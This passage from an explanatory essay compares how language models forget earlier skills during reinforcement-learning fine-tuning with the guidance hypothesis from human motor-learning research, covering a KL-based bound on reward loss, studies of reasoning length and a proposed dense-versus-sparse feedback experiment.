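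loss of reward ≤ B √(H · D / 2)

*B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and *D* is the average KL per token on the old task. The principle is sound, but the limit is loose. For pass-or-fail answers of up to 1,000 tokens, it guarantees a loss of no more than 10 points only if *D* is below 0.00002.

Training for longer can also increase the damage. In a small study, Singh, Singha and colleagues (*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, 2025) rewarded models only for correct final answers. As training went on, the models' reasoning grew longer and then shorter. Their scores on other tasks began to fall quickly once the reasoning started to shrink, and kept falling.

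### Where the likeness to people ends

In *Denser ≠ Better*, the model with denser feedback did better at mathematics at first, then lost nearly all of its advantage over the original model when the researchers trained it on three more tasks, again with dense feedback. This looks like the reversal that the guidance hypothesis predicts, but the loss came from the further training, not from the passage of time, which can make people forget before a delayed retention test.

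The sequence therefore can't show whether dense feedback made the mathematics easier to forget or made the later training more destructive. To find out, researchers could teach mathematics to one model with dense feedback and to another with sparse feedback until both reach the same score, then train both identically on a second task. If the model taught with dense feedback forgot more mathematics, the cause would be how it had learned the skill, which is closer to what the guidance hypothesis claims about people.

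Most of the other comparisons are less like the human research, because they measure damage to skills the model had before the experiment began. Motor-learning researchers don't usually test whether frequent feedback on a golf putt makes someone worse at throwing darts.

Psychologists' distinction between learning and performance does apply to models, since a low score after further training may hide a skill that the model still has. Chen and colleagues cite research in which a little retraining, or a well-chosen prompt, restored forgotten abilities. A model that wins no comparisons in a conversation test after learning arithmetic may still be able to hold a conversation, and the amount of retraining it needs to recover would help show how much it has lost.
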